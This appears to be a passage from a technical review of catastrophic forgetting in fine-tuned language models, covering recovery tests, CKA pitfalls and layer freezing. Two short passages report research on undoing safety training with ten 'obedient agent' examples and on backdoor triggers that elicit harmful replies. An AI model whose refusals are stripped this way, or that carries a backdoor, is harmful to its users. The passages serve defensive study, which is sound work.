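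Fine-tuning had two stages. Task 0 consisted of questions and short answers about people whose biographies the model had already been trained on, so the model learned to answer questions but learned no new facts. Task 1 used the same kinds of question for 20,000 people who were new to the model, so it also had to learn the facts.

Accuracy on Task 0 dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of training on Task 1. Those steps covered 7,200 question-answer pairs, at 48 per step, or 6% of one pass through the new data.

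To test whether the facts were gone, the researchers took versions of the model saved throughout training, fine-tuned each one for a single pass on half of the Task 0 questions, and tested it on the other half. They had drawn the attributes at random, so the model could learn almost nothing about the second half from the first, except for the employer's city, which follows from the employer. If a model lacked the facts and always named the same university, it would be right about once in 300 times. Accuracy after this fine-tuning stayed close to 100% during the 150 steps in which ordinary accuracy collapsed. It was still 96% at the end of Task 1, after 62,500 steps, so nearly all the facts must have remained in the weights.

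This is strong evidence that the model kept its knowledge, but weaker evidence that nothing changed except whether the model used it. If Task 0 covered 50,000 people, as an appendix to the paper states, then retraining on half of its questions used 150,000 pairs, about twenty times as many as caused the damage. That could be enough to rebuild a damaged procedure for finding a fact and writing it out. The test also doesn't show which layers were damaged, because the retraining could change any of them.

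Unstable early training does not fully explain the drop. With AdamW, a common variant of Adam, reducing the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ only delayed the drop from about step 200 to about step 1,000. The drop also occurred with plain gradient descent, after about 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, so the way Adam enlarges small gradients can't be the whole cause. The amount of new material did matter, since there was little forgetting of any kind when each new task covered only 20 or 200 people.

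### What changed in the first 150 steps

Zheng and colleagues plotted the loss on both tasks over a plane in weight space spanned by the direction of the first 150 training steps on Task 1 and the direction of the remaining steps. Along the first direction, the loss on Task 1 falls steeply while the loss on Task 0 climbs, so the weight changes that initially help the new task hurt the old one. The training path later turns toward a minimum for Task 1, and the loss on Task 0 dips slightly before rising again.

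They also compared the weight updates from different periods of training. For each weight matrix, they used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for 99% of an update. They then measured the angle between each direction u from one period and its projection Pu onto the space covered by another period's directions, and averaged the results:

θ = average over u of arccos(‖Pu‖), for u of length 1

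An angle near zero means the two updates lie in nearly the same space, and an angle near 90 degrees means their spaces barely overlap. The first 150 steps of Task 1 changed the weights in nearly the same space as Task 0 had. Later steps used a different space, most clearly in the bottom layers and the input embeddings. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the early steps undo the alignment learned in Task 0, and that the bottom layers are crucial for alignment.

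The angle alone can't show that anything was undone, because it is the same whether the second update reverses the first or continues in its direction. The case for undoing therefore depends on the loss plot and the fall in accuracy. Any undoing also can't simply retrace the earlier steps, because when the researchers repeated the start of Task 1 ten times, the update directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.4. Preventing the weights from moving along the average of these directions raised the final accuracy on Task 0 from 11% to 13% at best.

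The emphasis on the bottom layers doesn't fit the timing, because their updates become distinctive only after step 150, when accuracy on the old task has already collapsed. Those updates can't explain the collapse, though they may explain why the ability did not come back.

The representations also changed in two stages. Their main direction of variation shifted noticeably in the early steps and again in the later ones, but it ended Task 1 almost where it started. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the two shifts cancel out because both tasks are question answering. The shifts appeared to start in the lower layers and move upward, so changes seen near the output can begin lower in the network.

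### A proof about updates at right angles

The paper's theory tries to explain how training can change outputs without destroying knowledge. It replaces the transformer with a stack of linear layers that have residual connections:

X_l = (I + W_l) X_{l−1}

Here I is the identity matrix, which passes the input through unchanged. Fine-tuning adds a small matrix ΔW_l to each W_l. The central assumption is that W_lᵀ ΔW_l = 0, meaning that the update writes only in directions at right angles to those the old matrix writes in. For a single layer without the residual connection, where Y = WX, the output shifts by ΔW X, and

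Yᵀ (ΔW X) = Xᵀ Wᵀ ΔW X = 0

The old output is still there, and the change adds only directions at right angles to it, so a later layer could recover the old output by ignoring the new directions.

This guarantee fails once the residual connection is included. Suppose W multiplies the first coordinate by 0.1 and discards the second, while ΔW adds a tenth of the first coordinate to the second. The assumption holds because the outputs of the two matrices are orthogonal. But for the input (1, 1), the layer's original output is (1.1, 1) and the shift is (0, 0.1). The cosine between them is 0.67, far from the 0 of a right angle.

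For the layers with residual connections, Zheng and colleagues prove that the shift along the main direction of the output is of order δ + ε, where δ bounds the size of each W_l and ε bounds the size of each ΔW_l. But any update of size ε shifts a layer's output by at most order ε, whether or not the update is at right angles. The proof therefore shows only that small updates have small effects, which is not enough to support the explanation.

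A further result limits the total shift after L layers:

‖X̃_L − X_L‖ ≤ L ε (1 + δ)^(L−1) ‖X_0‖

where X̃_L is the output after fine-tuning. With 12 layers, an ε of 0.001 and a δ of 0.01, the output can move by at most about 1.3% of the input's size. Freezing six layers roughly halves this limit, whichever six they are. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that freezing the top layers could help as much if every layer's updates met the assumption. They favour the bottom layers because of the measured angles.

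### Freezing the bottom layers

Their remedy is to freeze the input embeddings and the lowest layers during Task 1. They compared it with several established methods on the invented biographies. EWC penalises changes to parameters that were important for the old task, and LAMOL has the model generate imitations of the old data for replay. Gradient projection, described above, is meant to block the early direction. The task vector method subtracts part of the weight change that Task 1 produced.

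| Method | Accuracy on Task 0 | Accuracy on Task 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Gradient projection | 13.3% | 99.9% |
| EWC | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| LAMOL | 18.9% | 99.9% |
| Task vector | 22.6% | 99.4% |
| Bottom 8 layers frozen | 39.7% | 99.9% |
| Bottom 7 layers frozen, stopped early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 20% of the old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |

Freezing layers reached 44% accuracy on the old task, while the other methods that used no old data reached at most 23%. This comparison includes only settings that kept accuracy on the new task above 99%. A different setting of the task vector method reached 30.8% on the old task but lowered accuracy on the new one to 95.8%. Early stopping accounted for part of the best result, adding almost three points when eight layers were frozen.

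Freezing the bottom layers during fine-tuning roughly quadrupled accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that nearly all the damage comes from changes to the last layers. Those layers could still change, so if the claim were true, accuracy should have stayed near 11%.

But the result doesn't show that most of the damage is in the bottom layers either. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score on the old task by about 89 points, and the best freeze still lowered it by about 56, so the frozen part had a causal share of roughly 37%. Most of the forgetting happened without any change to that part, even though it contained more than half of the model's parameters. Changes to the last layers may also do harm only in combination with changes lower down, as Zhu and colleagues found in their image-and-text model. If so, freezing either part would help. The paper's comparison of methods doesn't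 include freezing the same number of top layers, which would be the obvious test.

The dataset may exaggerate the role of the bottom layers. The names of old and new people come from the same pools, which contain 800 names split between first and middle names, and 1,000 surnames. To learn about a new person, the model must attach facts to a new combination of familiar names. If the lower layers combine the parts of a name, training on new people would interfere with old ones especially in those layers. Most fine-tuning data does not overlap with old knowledge in this way.

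Results from other settings are mixed. Zheng and colleagues tested two versions of the remedy, one that froze layers throughout and one that froze them only after the model had learned the first of several tasks. The table gives the average score after the last task, with the best result for the delayed version.

| Setting | Ordinary fine-tuning | Frozen after the first task | 3 layers frozen throughout | 6 layers frozen throughout |
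|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight instruction tasks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 47.4 | 50.3 (3 layers) | 53.2 | 51.9 |
| Ten sets of factual edits, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 62.5 | 70.9 (1 layer) | 53.8 | 51.5 |
| Ten sets of new concepts, Pythia-410M | 36.0 | 42.2 (2 layers) | 33.7 | 30.3 |

In two of the three settings, freezing three or six layers from the start was worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues explain that a model needs to change its lower layers when a task brings both a new format and new facts, but not when it has already learned the format. The same may be true of a new language. When Han and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Korean, freezing the six lowest layers worsened both retention and learning. Since freezing helps only with the right number of layers and at the right time, it is poor evidence that forgetting generally happens in particular layers.

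### When retraining stops working

Even if the knowledge survives at first, longer training may eventually destroy it. In *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?* (2024), Zhang, Cao and colleagues distinguished "pseudo forgetting", which brief retraining can reverse, from "actual forgetting", which it can't. They trained Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the Alpaca instruction data for ten passes. After different numbers of passes, they tried to restore the model with one pass over about 40,000 passages of web text, which contained as many tokens as one pass over the Alpaca data. They chose passages to which Llama already gave a high probability, so that the text would probably be familiar and teach the model little.

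This retraining returned the model's perplexity on other web text to about its original level, no matter how far it had risen. Scores on MMLU and ARC, two tests of knowledge, recovered fully only when the model was retrained early in fine-tuning. The 7-billion-parameter model no longer regained its original scores after about four passes over the instructions, and the 13-billion-parameter model after about two. Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models lose knowledge sooner, but two sizes from one model family are weak evidence for a trend.

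The early restored models did better than the original model. Retraining and instruction tuning together had evidently added something, so the restored score doesn't measure only what the model had retained. A model could lose some facts, gain test-taking skill and end up with the same score. Separating the two effects would require training the original model on the same web text and comparing the restored models with the result. The differences are also small: the 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU scores all lay between about 41% and 47%.

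The late failures are easier to interpret as real loss, but they don't prove it, because the model got only one pass of retraining whether it had seen the instructions once or ten times. Restored perplexity doesn't prove that the knowledge survived either, because perplexity is averaged over ordinary text and losing rare facts barely changes it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model's growing memorisation of the instruction data damages its older knowledge. Memorisation did rise as the scores fell, but anything else that grows with training would also have risen.

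### What a recovery test may supply

Retraining can create some abilities as well as reveal them. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples, none explicitly harmful, that present the model as an "absolutely obedient agent". After ten training steps, it failed to refuse 99.8% of harmful requests, up from 0%. They then trained it on ten refusals that the original model had written to other harmful requests, and the figure dropped to 0.77%.

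The original safety training probably used more than 100,000 examples, so ten examples are unlikely to have taught all of it again. They may have restored the model's ability to recognise harmful requests, or only taught it a general habit of refusing. One of the ten is a refusal to explain how to evict a tenant legally. The test counts only failures to refuse, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Testing the restored model on harmless requests would help to distinguish between the two possibilities.

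The freezing result for the same model has a similar weakness. With six bottom layers frozen, the model failed to refuse only 1.15% of harmful requests after the obedience training. But obedience was both the skill being taught and the damage being measured, so the low figure may mean that the model had not learned to obey in ten steps.

The biographies support a much firmer conclusion because one person's birthday gives no clue to another's. A recovery test is most convincing when the answers can't be inferred from the material used for recovery. Individual facts can meet this condition, but general skills and habits rarely do.

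Linear probes raise the same difficulty. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) uses them to examine how representations shift as a network learns one task after another. A probe has its own weights, which are trained on labelled examples. For ten classes and a representation of 768 numbers, it has 7,690 adjustable parameters. Its success shows only that a new output layer could do the old task with the current representations. Part of the accuracy can also come from the probe itself, which is why Ramasesh and colleagues ran a control on untrained networks.

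Changing the prompt doesn't change the weights, so if a plain rewording brings back the old answer, the current weights are enough to produce it. A prompt with hints or worked examples is less conclusive, because it may supply the format or part of the answer.

With every method, a failed recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one, because another prompt, a non-linear probe or longer retraining might have succeeded. Even the 4% of biographical answers that did not return after Task 1 may still be in the weights.

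## Why measured change grows with depth

Retraining can show that a model has kept an ability, but not which layers fine-tuning changed. To find those layers, researchers usually use a similarity score to compare each layer's representations before and after fine-tuning. The largest difference is usually near the output. Ramasesh and colleagues found this in image classifiers, Merchant and colleagues in BERT, and Zhao and colleagues in models of up to 32 billion parameters. This pattern could mean that training rewrites the last layers and leaves the others mostly unchanged, but it could also come from a score that is more sensitive to some changes than others, from small changes that add up from layer to layer, or from larger training steps near the output.

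### What a CKA score can hide

Consider a layer that describes four inputs with two features. The first feature has the values (1, 1, −1, −1) on the four inputs, and the second has (1, −1, 1, −1). Each feature's squares add up to 4. If fine-tuning deletes the second feature, then

CKA = 4² / (√(4² + 4²) × 4) = 0.71

Now make the first feature ten times larger, so that its squares add up to 400. Deleting the second feature gives

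CKA = 400² / (√(400² + 4²) × 400) = 0.99995

The layer has lost the same information in both cases. Any later step that relied on the second feature can no longer use it, yet the second score suggests no change. Deleting the large feature instead would give a CKA of 0.01.

Procrustes distance depends less strongly on feature size than CKA does. Deleting the second feature gives a distance of 0.77 when the features are equally large and 0.10 when the first is ten times larger. The distance is roughly proportional to the relative size of the lost feature, whereas 1 − CKA shrinks with the fourth power of that size. A few large dimensions can therefore determine the CKA score almost entirely.

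This happens in real models too. Ding and colleagues took the last layer of BERT and deleted its directions of variation one by one, starting with the smallest. Their baseline was the distance between two BERT models that differ only in their random starting weights. CKA distance exceeded its baseline only after they had deleted 97% of the directions. By then, the accuracy of a linear probe for whether a sentence is positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance exceeded its baseline after they had deleted about 85%, when the probe's accuracy was still 70%.

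Small disturbances spread over all the inputs are also hard to detect with CKA. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a random disturbance of the distances between inputs lowers CKA by about σ²/(2ς²), where σ is the size of the disturbance and ς is the overall spread of the distances. A disturbance one tenth as large as the spread therefore lowers CKA by only about 0.005.

### Low scores without any loss

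CKA can also report a large change where a network has lost nothing. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, presented at ICLR in 2023, studied what happens when some of the inputs move together in one direction and the rest stay put. They proved that, as the moved inputs get further away, the CKA between the old and new representations approaches

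ρ / (1 − ρ) × ‖m‖² / E‖x‖² × √D

Here ρ is the share of inputs that stay, m is the average of their original representations, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the original representations, and D estimates how many directions those representations use.

In the example with two equally large features, suppose the two inputs with a first feature of 1 move further out along that feature. Half of the inputs stay where they are, so the first factor is 1. The second is 1/2 and the third is √2, so the limit is 0.71. Deleting a whole feature gave the same score, but here the layer has lost nothing, because the line that separated the two pairs of inputs still separates them. The shift would also not affect a following layer whose weights are at right angles to it.

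A single outlier can have a much larger effect. If one input out of 290 moves far away, 289 stay, so the first factor is 289. Because the original representations are centred on zero, the average of those 289 is 1/289 as long as the moved input's original vector. For an input of average length, the second factor is then 1/289², and the first two factors multiply to 1/289. If the representations use about 16 directions, CKA approaches 0.014, so two layers whose representations match on the other 289 inputs look almost unrelated. Davari and colleagues also used optimisation to raise or lower CKA in trained networks with little effect on the networks' behaviour.

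Other work has found similar failures of CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives that strong irrelevant noise lowers the CKA between otherwise identical representations to the order of √(k/P), where k is the number of directions the clean representation uses and P is the number of inputs. For 10 directions and 290 inputs, that is about 0.19. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function and still have a CKA arbitrarily close to zero, and that duplicated features are enough to cause this.

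So a low CKA score at the last layer doesn't prove damage there, and a high score at a middle layer doesn't rule out damage at that layer. Ramasesh and colleagues also reset layers and trained probes, which gives their findings support that studies reporting only CKA lack.

### How much the choice of score matters in language models

Billa measured change with both CKA and Procrustes distance, so his results show how much the pattern depends on the measure used. He sampled seven depths and calculated the share of the total change that occurred at the last one. Using 1 − CKA, the final layer's share averaged 41% in BERT-base and 98% in GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, across his ordinary training runs. If the change were spread evenly, each depth would account for 14%.

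The shares are smaller with Procrustes distance. The table gives the shares under both measures for individual runs in which the models continued their original kind of training, predicting missing or next words, on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Final layer's share, by 1 − CKA | Final layer's share, by Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 44% | 27% |
| GPT-2 medium | 99% | 62% |
| OPT-125m | 100% | 56% |
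| Pythia-160m | 59% | 28% |

The last sample has the largest share by either measure, so CKA did not create the pattern in these runs. CKA did exaggerate the pattern, partly because 1 − CKA tends to grow with the square of a small change, which makes the largest value stand out more.

In GPT-2, too, a few large dimensions seem to hide changes in the rest. At 90% depth, its Procrustes distance was 0.147 but its 1 − CKA was only 0.001. BERT-base had almost the same Procrustes distance at 60% depth, 0.151, but its 1 − CKA was 0.016, sixteen times as large. If the last sample was taken after the final normalisation, which rescales every dimension, that step may have shrunk the large dimensions and exposed changes already present in earlier layers. Part of GPT-2's jump at the end would then come from the normalisation rather than from changed weights in the last layer.

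### The choice of inputs and the averaging over tokens

CKA tends to be too high when there are fewer inputs than dimensions. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared matrices of random numbers and found that the ordinary score climbed toward its maximum as they added columns, although the matrices had nothing in common. For N inputs and two random representations with P dimensions each, an approximation they cite simplifies to

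CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

With Billa's 290 inputs, two unrelated random representations would have a CKA score of about 0.73 at BERT-base's 768 dimensions and 0.93 at 4,096 dimensions. A debiased version of CKA, which Murphy and colleagues recommend, correctly gives about zero.

Real representations vary mostly along a few directions, so the bias is weaker than in random data. Some of Billa's runs on Pythia-160m, which also has 768 dimensions, have a CKA below 0.05. But the upward bias may differ between layers because it grows with the number of directions the representations use. Zhao and colleagues found that this number is highest in the middle of the network and much lower in the last fifth. Ordinary CKA with few inputs could therefore make the middle layers look more stable than the last ones. Repeating the comparison with the debiased score would test this.

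The number and kind of inputs also affect the measurements. In a comparison of image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that most versions of CKA became stable at 10,000 images. Billa used far fewer inputs, mostly mathematical and relational statements. When he repeated the BERT-base analysis with 290 sentences from Wikipedia, some results shifted by more than a quarter, but measured change still grew toward the output for all five training objectives, and the objectives kept the same order.

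Averaging over tokens can hide most of a local change. If fine-tuning shifts the representation of one token in a 20-token sentence, the sentence's average moves a twentieth as far as it would if all 20 tokens had shifted in the same way. Because 1 − CKA grows with the square of that distance, it rises about 400 times less. A model could therefore forget a fact it retrieves at a single name while a CKA score computed on sentence averages barely changes.

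CKA and Procrustes distance also subtract the average representation over all inputs before comparing, so they miss any shift that all inputs share. Suppose the late layers add the same vector to every final representation, raising the scores of number words on every input, much like the drift Zhu and colleagues observed. Every prediction would change, but CKA would stay at 1 and Procrustes distance at 0. Zhao and colleagues also measured the distance between average representations, which detects such a shift.

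### Small changes that add up

Because each representation in a transformer is a running total, the change in it is also a sum:

δh_L = δh_0 + δΔ_1 + δΔ_2 + … + δΔ_L

where δh_0 is the change in the input embedding and δΔ_ℓ is the change in what layer ℓ adds. Suppose the embedding stays the same and each of 32 layers contributes a change of equal length r. If all the changes point in the same direction, the total is 8r after layer 8 and 32r after layer 32, four times as much. If they point in random directions, the total grows with the square root of the number of layers, so it is twice as large at layer 32. The last representation would have changed most even though no layer had changed more than any other.

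However, the scores measure change relative to the size of the representation, and the running total usually gets longer with depth. If its length doubles between layers 8 and 32, the relative change still doubles for aligned changes but stays the same for random ones. If its length quadruples, the relative change stays the same for aligned changes and halves for random ones.

Accumulation explains a gradual rise much better than a sudden one. If each layer adds an equal change in the same direction, the total grows by only 11% between 90% and 100% of depth. In GPT-2, Procrustes distance rose more than fivefold over this range, from 0.147 to 0.795. Something specific to the end of the network, in either the last layer's weights or the final normalisation, must have caused most of that rise. In BERT-base, the distance rose by 36%, from 0.243 to 0.330, which is closer to what accumulation could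 produce but still too much for equal changes.

A layer's output can also change when its weights have not, because its input has changed. If every layer enlarged an incoming change by 5%, a change entering the first layer would be about three times as large after 24 layers. Layers can also shrink a change instead of enlarging it.

In Billa's data, whether a change grows or shrinks as it passes through frozen layers depends on the model. In one set of runs, he froze the lower half of the layers, but the representations there still changed, presumably because the embeddings beneath them were free to train. In BERT-base, the Procrustes distance grew from 0.058 at 10% depth to 0.090 at 40%, while in GPT-2 it fell from 0.091 to 0.016.

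The same runs give a rough test of how much the lower layers contribute to the change at the last layer. If all layers contributed equally and nothing else changed, freezing half of them would leave 50% of the final change with aligned contributions and about 71% with random ones. The table shows the Procrustes distances at the last layer after continued training on Wikipedia text. The first column is for training with the same learning rate for all layers.

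| Model | All layers trained | Lower half frozen | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.344 | 0.323 | 94% |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.813 | 0.756 | 93% |
| OPT-125m | 0.285 | 0.255 | 89% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.285 | 0.239 | 84% |

Much more of the change remained than equal contributions would leave, so accumulation from the lower half accounts for little of the change at the last layer in these models. The upper layers may have changed more to make up for the frozen ones, so the lower half's contribution could be somewhat larger than the table suggests. The runs also don't show how changes add up within the upper half.

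### Larger steps near the output

Gradients are often largest in the last layers, which are closest to the loss. If this makes the weights there move further, the rise in measured change may reflect the training procedure more than the layers' function. Adam weakens this effect but does not remove it. Gradients that keep changing sign still produce shorter steps, and a step of a given size changes a layer with small weights proportionally more.

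Billa tested this directly. His study comprises 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with between 110 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Most are transformers, but he included one recurrent network, RWKV, and one state-space model, Mamba, which also processes text step by step. The objectives included the models' original one, such as filling in masked words or predicting the next token, and a version where the model restores longer missing spans. Two others, SimCSE and Barlow Twins, train a model to give matching representations to two versions of the same sentence. He measured change at 10, 25, 40, 60, 75, 90 and 100% of depth and fitted a straight line to the seven values:

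Δ(d) = αd + β

Here d is the relative depth and α is the slope, which Billa calls the locality gradient. A slope of 0.27 means the Procrustes distance rises by 0.27 from the first layer of the network to the last.

The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs with ordinary training methods, but in 8 of the 20 ordinary runs on Pythia-160m, an earlier layer changed more than the last one. With SimCSE, for example, the distance was 0.13 at 10% depth, between 0.98 and 1.18 from 25% to 90%, and 0.57 at the end. The middle of the network changed about twice as much as the last layer, yet the slope was still 0.42, mostly because the first value was so low.

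To remove differences in step size, Billa rescaled the update of every layer after each training step so that

‖ΔW_ℓ‖ / ‖W_ℓ‖ = 0.001

where W_ℓ stands for all the weights of layer ℓ. This "equal-step" control keeps the direction of each layer's update but makes all layers move by the same proportion of their size. If larger steps near the output had caused the whole pattern, the slope should disappear. The table gives Procrustes slopes for three of the five small models he tested this way.

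| Model | Training objective | Slope, ordinary training | Slope, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Masked words | 0.265 | 0.238 |
| BERT-base | Missing spans | 0.234 | 0.239 |
| BERT-base | SimCSE | 0.546 | 0.668 |
| BERT-base | Barlow Twins | 0.639 | 0.666 |
| GPT-2 medium | Next token | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| GPT-2 medium | Missing spans | 0.438 | 0.595 |
| GPT-2 medium | SimCSE | 0.849 | −0.006 |
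| GPT-2 medium | Barlow Twins | 0.648 | 0.384 |
| Pythia-160m | Next token | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| Pythia-160m | Missing spans | 0.179 | 0.018 |
| Pythia-160m | SimCSE | 0.418 | −0.106 |
| Pythia-160m | Barlow Twins | 0.283 | −0.236 |

The slope barely changed or became steeper in BERT-base, and in GPT-2 when it predicts text, so larger steps near the output cannot explain the slope in those cases. In Pythia-160m, the slope nearly vanished or reversed.

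Billa links the difference to how the layers are built. In BERT, GPT-2 and OPT, the feed-forward network reads the output of attention, while in Pythia and CodeGen, attention and the feed-forward network read the same representation in parallel. The slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 tests on the first design, but remained clearly positive in only 2 of 8 on the second, both on CodeGen.

Larger models did not fit this division. With next-token training, the slope of Pythia-1.4B rose from 0.174 to 0.265 under equal steps, although it vanished in the smaller Pythia. The slope of OPT-1.3B fell from 0.219 to 0.099, while that of OPT-125m rose from 0.208 to 0.296. The gap between the designs therefore reversed with size in these runs, although Billa describes it as narrowing. Two sizes per family and one equal-step run for each larger model are too few to show whether this is a trend.

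### How clean the equal-step control is

Lower learning rates in the lower layers explain little of the growth in measured change with depth. The ordinary runs in the table reduced the learning rate by 5% for each layer down, so the bottom layer of a 12-layer model trained at about 57% of the top layer's rate. That should itself make the change larger near the output. But fitting the same line to Billa's runs with a uniform learning rate gives slopes of 0.26 for BERT-base, 0.52 for GPT-2 and 0.13 for Pythia-160m on their original objectives, almost the same as in the ordinary runs.

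A more serious problem is the total amount of change. Billa chose the ratio of 0.001 to give about as much change overall as ordinary training, but in several models it gave far more. At 40% depth in Pythia-160m, next-token training produced a Procrustes distance of 0.96 with equal steps and 0.09 without. The final layer changed by 0.48, so a straight line fitted to the profile has a slope of zero despite a large hump in the middle. This run shows that large updates in the middle of Pythia-160m can change it a great deal, but not how the model would have changed if training had spread its usual, much smaller updates evenly.

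For SimCSE and Barlow Twins, equal steps also distort the lower layers. In models that predict the next token, the gradients in those layers are close to zero, and Billa explains that the control enlarges them to full size, including their noise. A slope can therefore collapse because the control distorted the early layers, even if larger steps in the late layers had not caused the slope.

The control also does not remove accumulation, because every layer still adds its change to the same running total. The last representation can therefore move most even when all weights have moved by the same proportion. Billa interprets a slope that survives the control as a sign of depth structure in the model itself, but accumulation could produce such a slope without any difference in what the layers do. He also notes that the same relative change in weights may not have the same effect in every layer,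 since one layer's weights may influence the output far more than another's.

The slope under ordinary training also depended on the new objective. Billa measured how far each new objective was from the original by comparing their gradients at the last layer before training. More distant objectives tended to have steeper slopes in eight of nine models, or in all nine with another distance measure. The steepest slope in BERT-base came from judging whether one sentence follows another, a task where the model's existing output head initially predicted yes for 88% of inputs, although the correct answer was yes for only half. Billa argues that training had to correct this bias and did so mostly near the output. The random heads in the image classifiers of Ramasesh and colleagues similarly concentrated damage near the output.

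All runs trained on Wikipedia text, and none used instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. The study measures change, not forgetting, so a steep slope does not imply that the model lost anything. Billa also tested whether the layers that change most are good places to train. He put LoRA corrections either in those layers or in randomly chosen ones, with the same number of trainable parameters. In Mamba, corrections in the layers that change most did better in five of six comparisons. In BERT-base, they did worse at predicting masked words, with a loss of 2.44 compared with 2.31 for random layers. Corrections in every layer did best, at 2.26.

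### Predicting the critical layers in advance

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, tried to predict which layers fine-tuning would alter most before any fine-tuning took place. They used CKA within a single model, comparing each layer with its neighbours:

δ_ℓ = average of CKA(X_ℓ, X_ℓ+j) for j from −k to k, leaving out j = 0

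A low value means the representation changes sharply around layer ℓ as the text passes through the network. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, the sharpest changes were between layers 8 and 14, with little change after layer 15. The sharpest changes were in similar layers for all five datasets tested, which is why these layers are called data-oblivious.

They then fine-tuned the models, replaced a few neighbouring layers at a time with the originals, and measured the loss on test data from the new task. The layers whose replacement raised the loss most count as critical. In five instruction-tuned models, the rank correlation between δ and this loss ranged from −0.51 to −0.97 across the five datasets. Replacing the layers where the original model changed its representations most therefore tended to raise the loss most.

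This places the most important changes in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat well below the output. Billa's profiles could still be consistent with this result, because he measured the total change accumulated by each depth, while Liu and colleagues tested what each group of altered weights contributed. A change to layer 12 can affect every representation above it. But the two studies also used different kinds of models. Billa used only base models, and in the one base model that Liu and colleagues tested, LLaMA-2-7B, the correlation was weak, between −0.31 and 0.15.

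Their analysis suggests that a few large directions drive δ. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, δ closely followed changes in the three largest directions of variation on four of the five datasets. When they removed the largest direction at layer 12, 87% of the model's answers kept their meaning, but 62% lost or changed template phrases such as an opening "Sure!". The direction that most influenced the score therefore mostly affected the reply's format. Removing all three made the model reason through each option instead of stating a conclusion.

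Two further experiments tested whether the prediction is useful. On two datasets, training only the five layers with the lowest δ reduced the loss faster than training the five with the highest. Liu and colleagues also trained models on data with a backdoor, a hidden phrase that triggers harmful replies. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the attack succeeded 35% of the time after ordinary training, 18% with the five highest-δ layers frozen and 9% with the five lowest-δ layers frozen. The same order held in the other two models they attacked. These results show that the choice of layers to train affects how well a model learns something new. Testing whether it also affects forgetting would require repeating the freezes and measuring how much the model retains of what it knew before.

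## Whether the layers that change most cause the forgetting

A layer can change a lot without doing harm. Suppose a network has two layers that each multiply their input by 1. If fine-tuning changes these multipliers to 2 and 0.5, both layers have changed a lot, but the network still gives the same output for every input. A small change can also do serious damage. If the scores of the two most probable tokens are 0.1 apart, a shift of 0.2 in one of them can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

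In the two-layer network, resetting the first number to 1 would halve every output. Undoing a layer's change can therefore cause a loss that fine-tuning did not.

### Freezing, restoring and training one part alone

A network can be divided into a part A and the rest, B, with original parameters A₀ and B₀. Ordinary fine-tuning changes these to A₁ and B₁. Three tests of A each leave the network with a different combination of parameters.

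| Test of part A | Final parameters | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze A during training | A₀, B₂ | Was a change in A necessary for the loss? |
| Restore A after training | A₀, B₁ | Is undoing the change in A enough to repair the loss? |
| Train only A | A₂, B₀ | Can changes in A cause a loss on their own? |

Freezing A during training and restoring it afterward both leave A with its original weights, so the resulting models differ only in B. The two methods can give different results if B adapts to the changed A during ordinary training, or if the harmful change occurs in B instead when A is frozen.

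Han and colleagues found that freezing the output table during training reduced forgetting, but resetting it afterward did not. When they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Korean mixed with 1% old text, freezing the whole table removed 74% of the forgetting. In runs with the same share of old text, fully resetting output embeddings after training made the forgetting worse, by 12% at the first of six checkpoints and 69% at the last.

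*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) gives another reason a repair may fail. In its simplified model, fine-tuning shifts the hidden states of old facts in a common direction, but each hidden state also drifts separately toward the answers of new facts that the model looks up in a similar way. Removing the common shift does not undo these separate drifts. The removal helps one group of old facts less and less as training continues, and hardly helps another group at all.

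Researchers can also train a linear probe on the damaged network. In an image classifier described in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), accuracy on an old task had fallen from 54.8% to zero, and a probe reached 41.5%. Probes on the first two blocks of the network reached 67% and 66%, above the classifier's original accuracy, so a probe's score doesn't measure what share of the old ability survived.

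### How the layers of four models changed

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* compares how much each layer changes during fine-tuning with how important that layer is for a task. The researchers fine-tuned all the parameters of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. They used three kinds of task, with two datasets for each: judging whether a review is positive or negative (Yelp and SST-2), answering questions about a passage (SQuAD and CoQA), and translating English into French (KDE4 and Tatoeba).

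They measured change in three ways. For attention, they compared how each head distributes its attention over the text before and after training, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_j p_j log(p_j / q_j)

Here p_j and q_j are the shares of attention given to position j in the old and new models. The layers that changed most by this measure differed between models and tasks.

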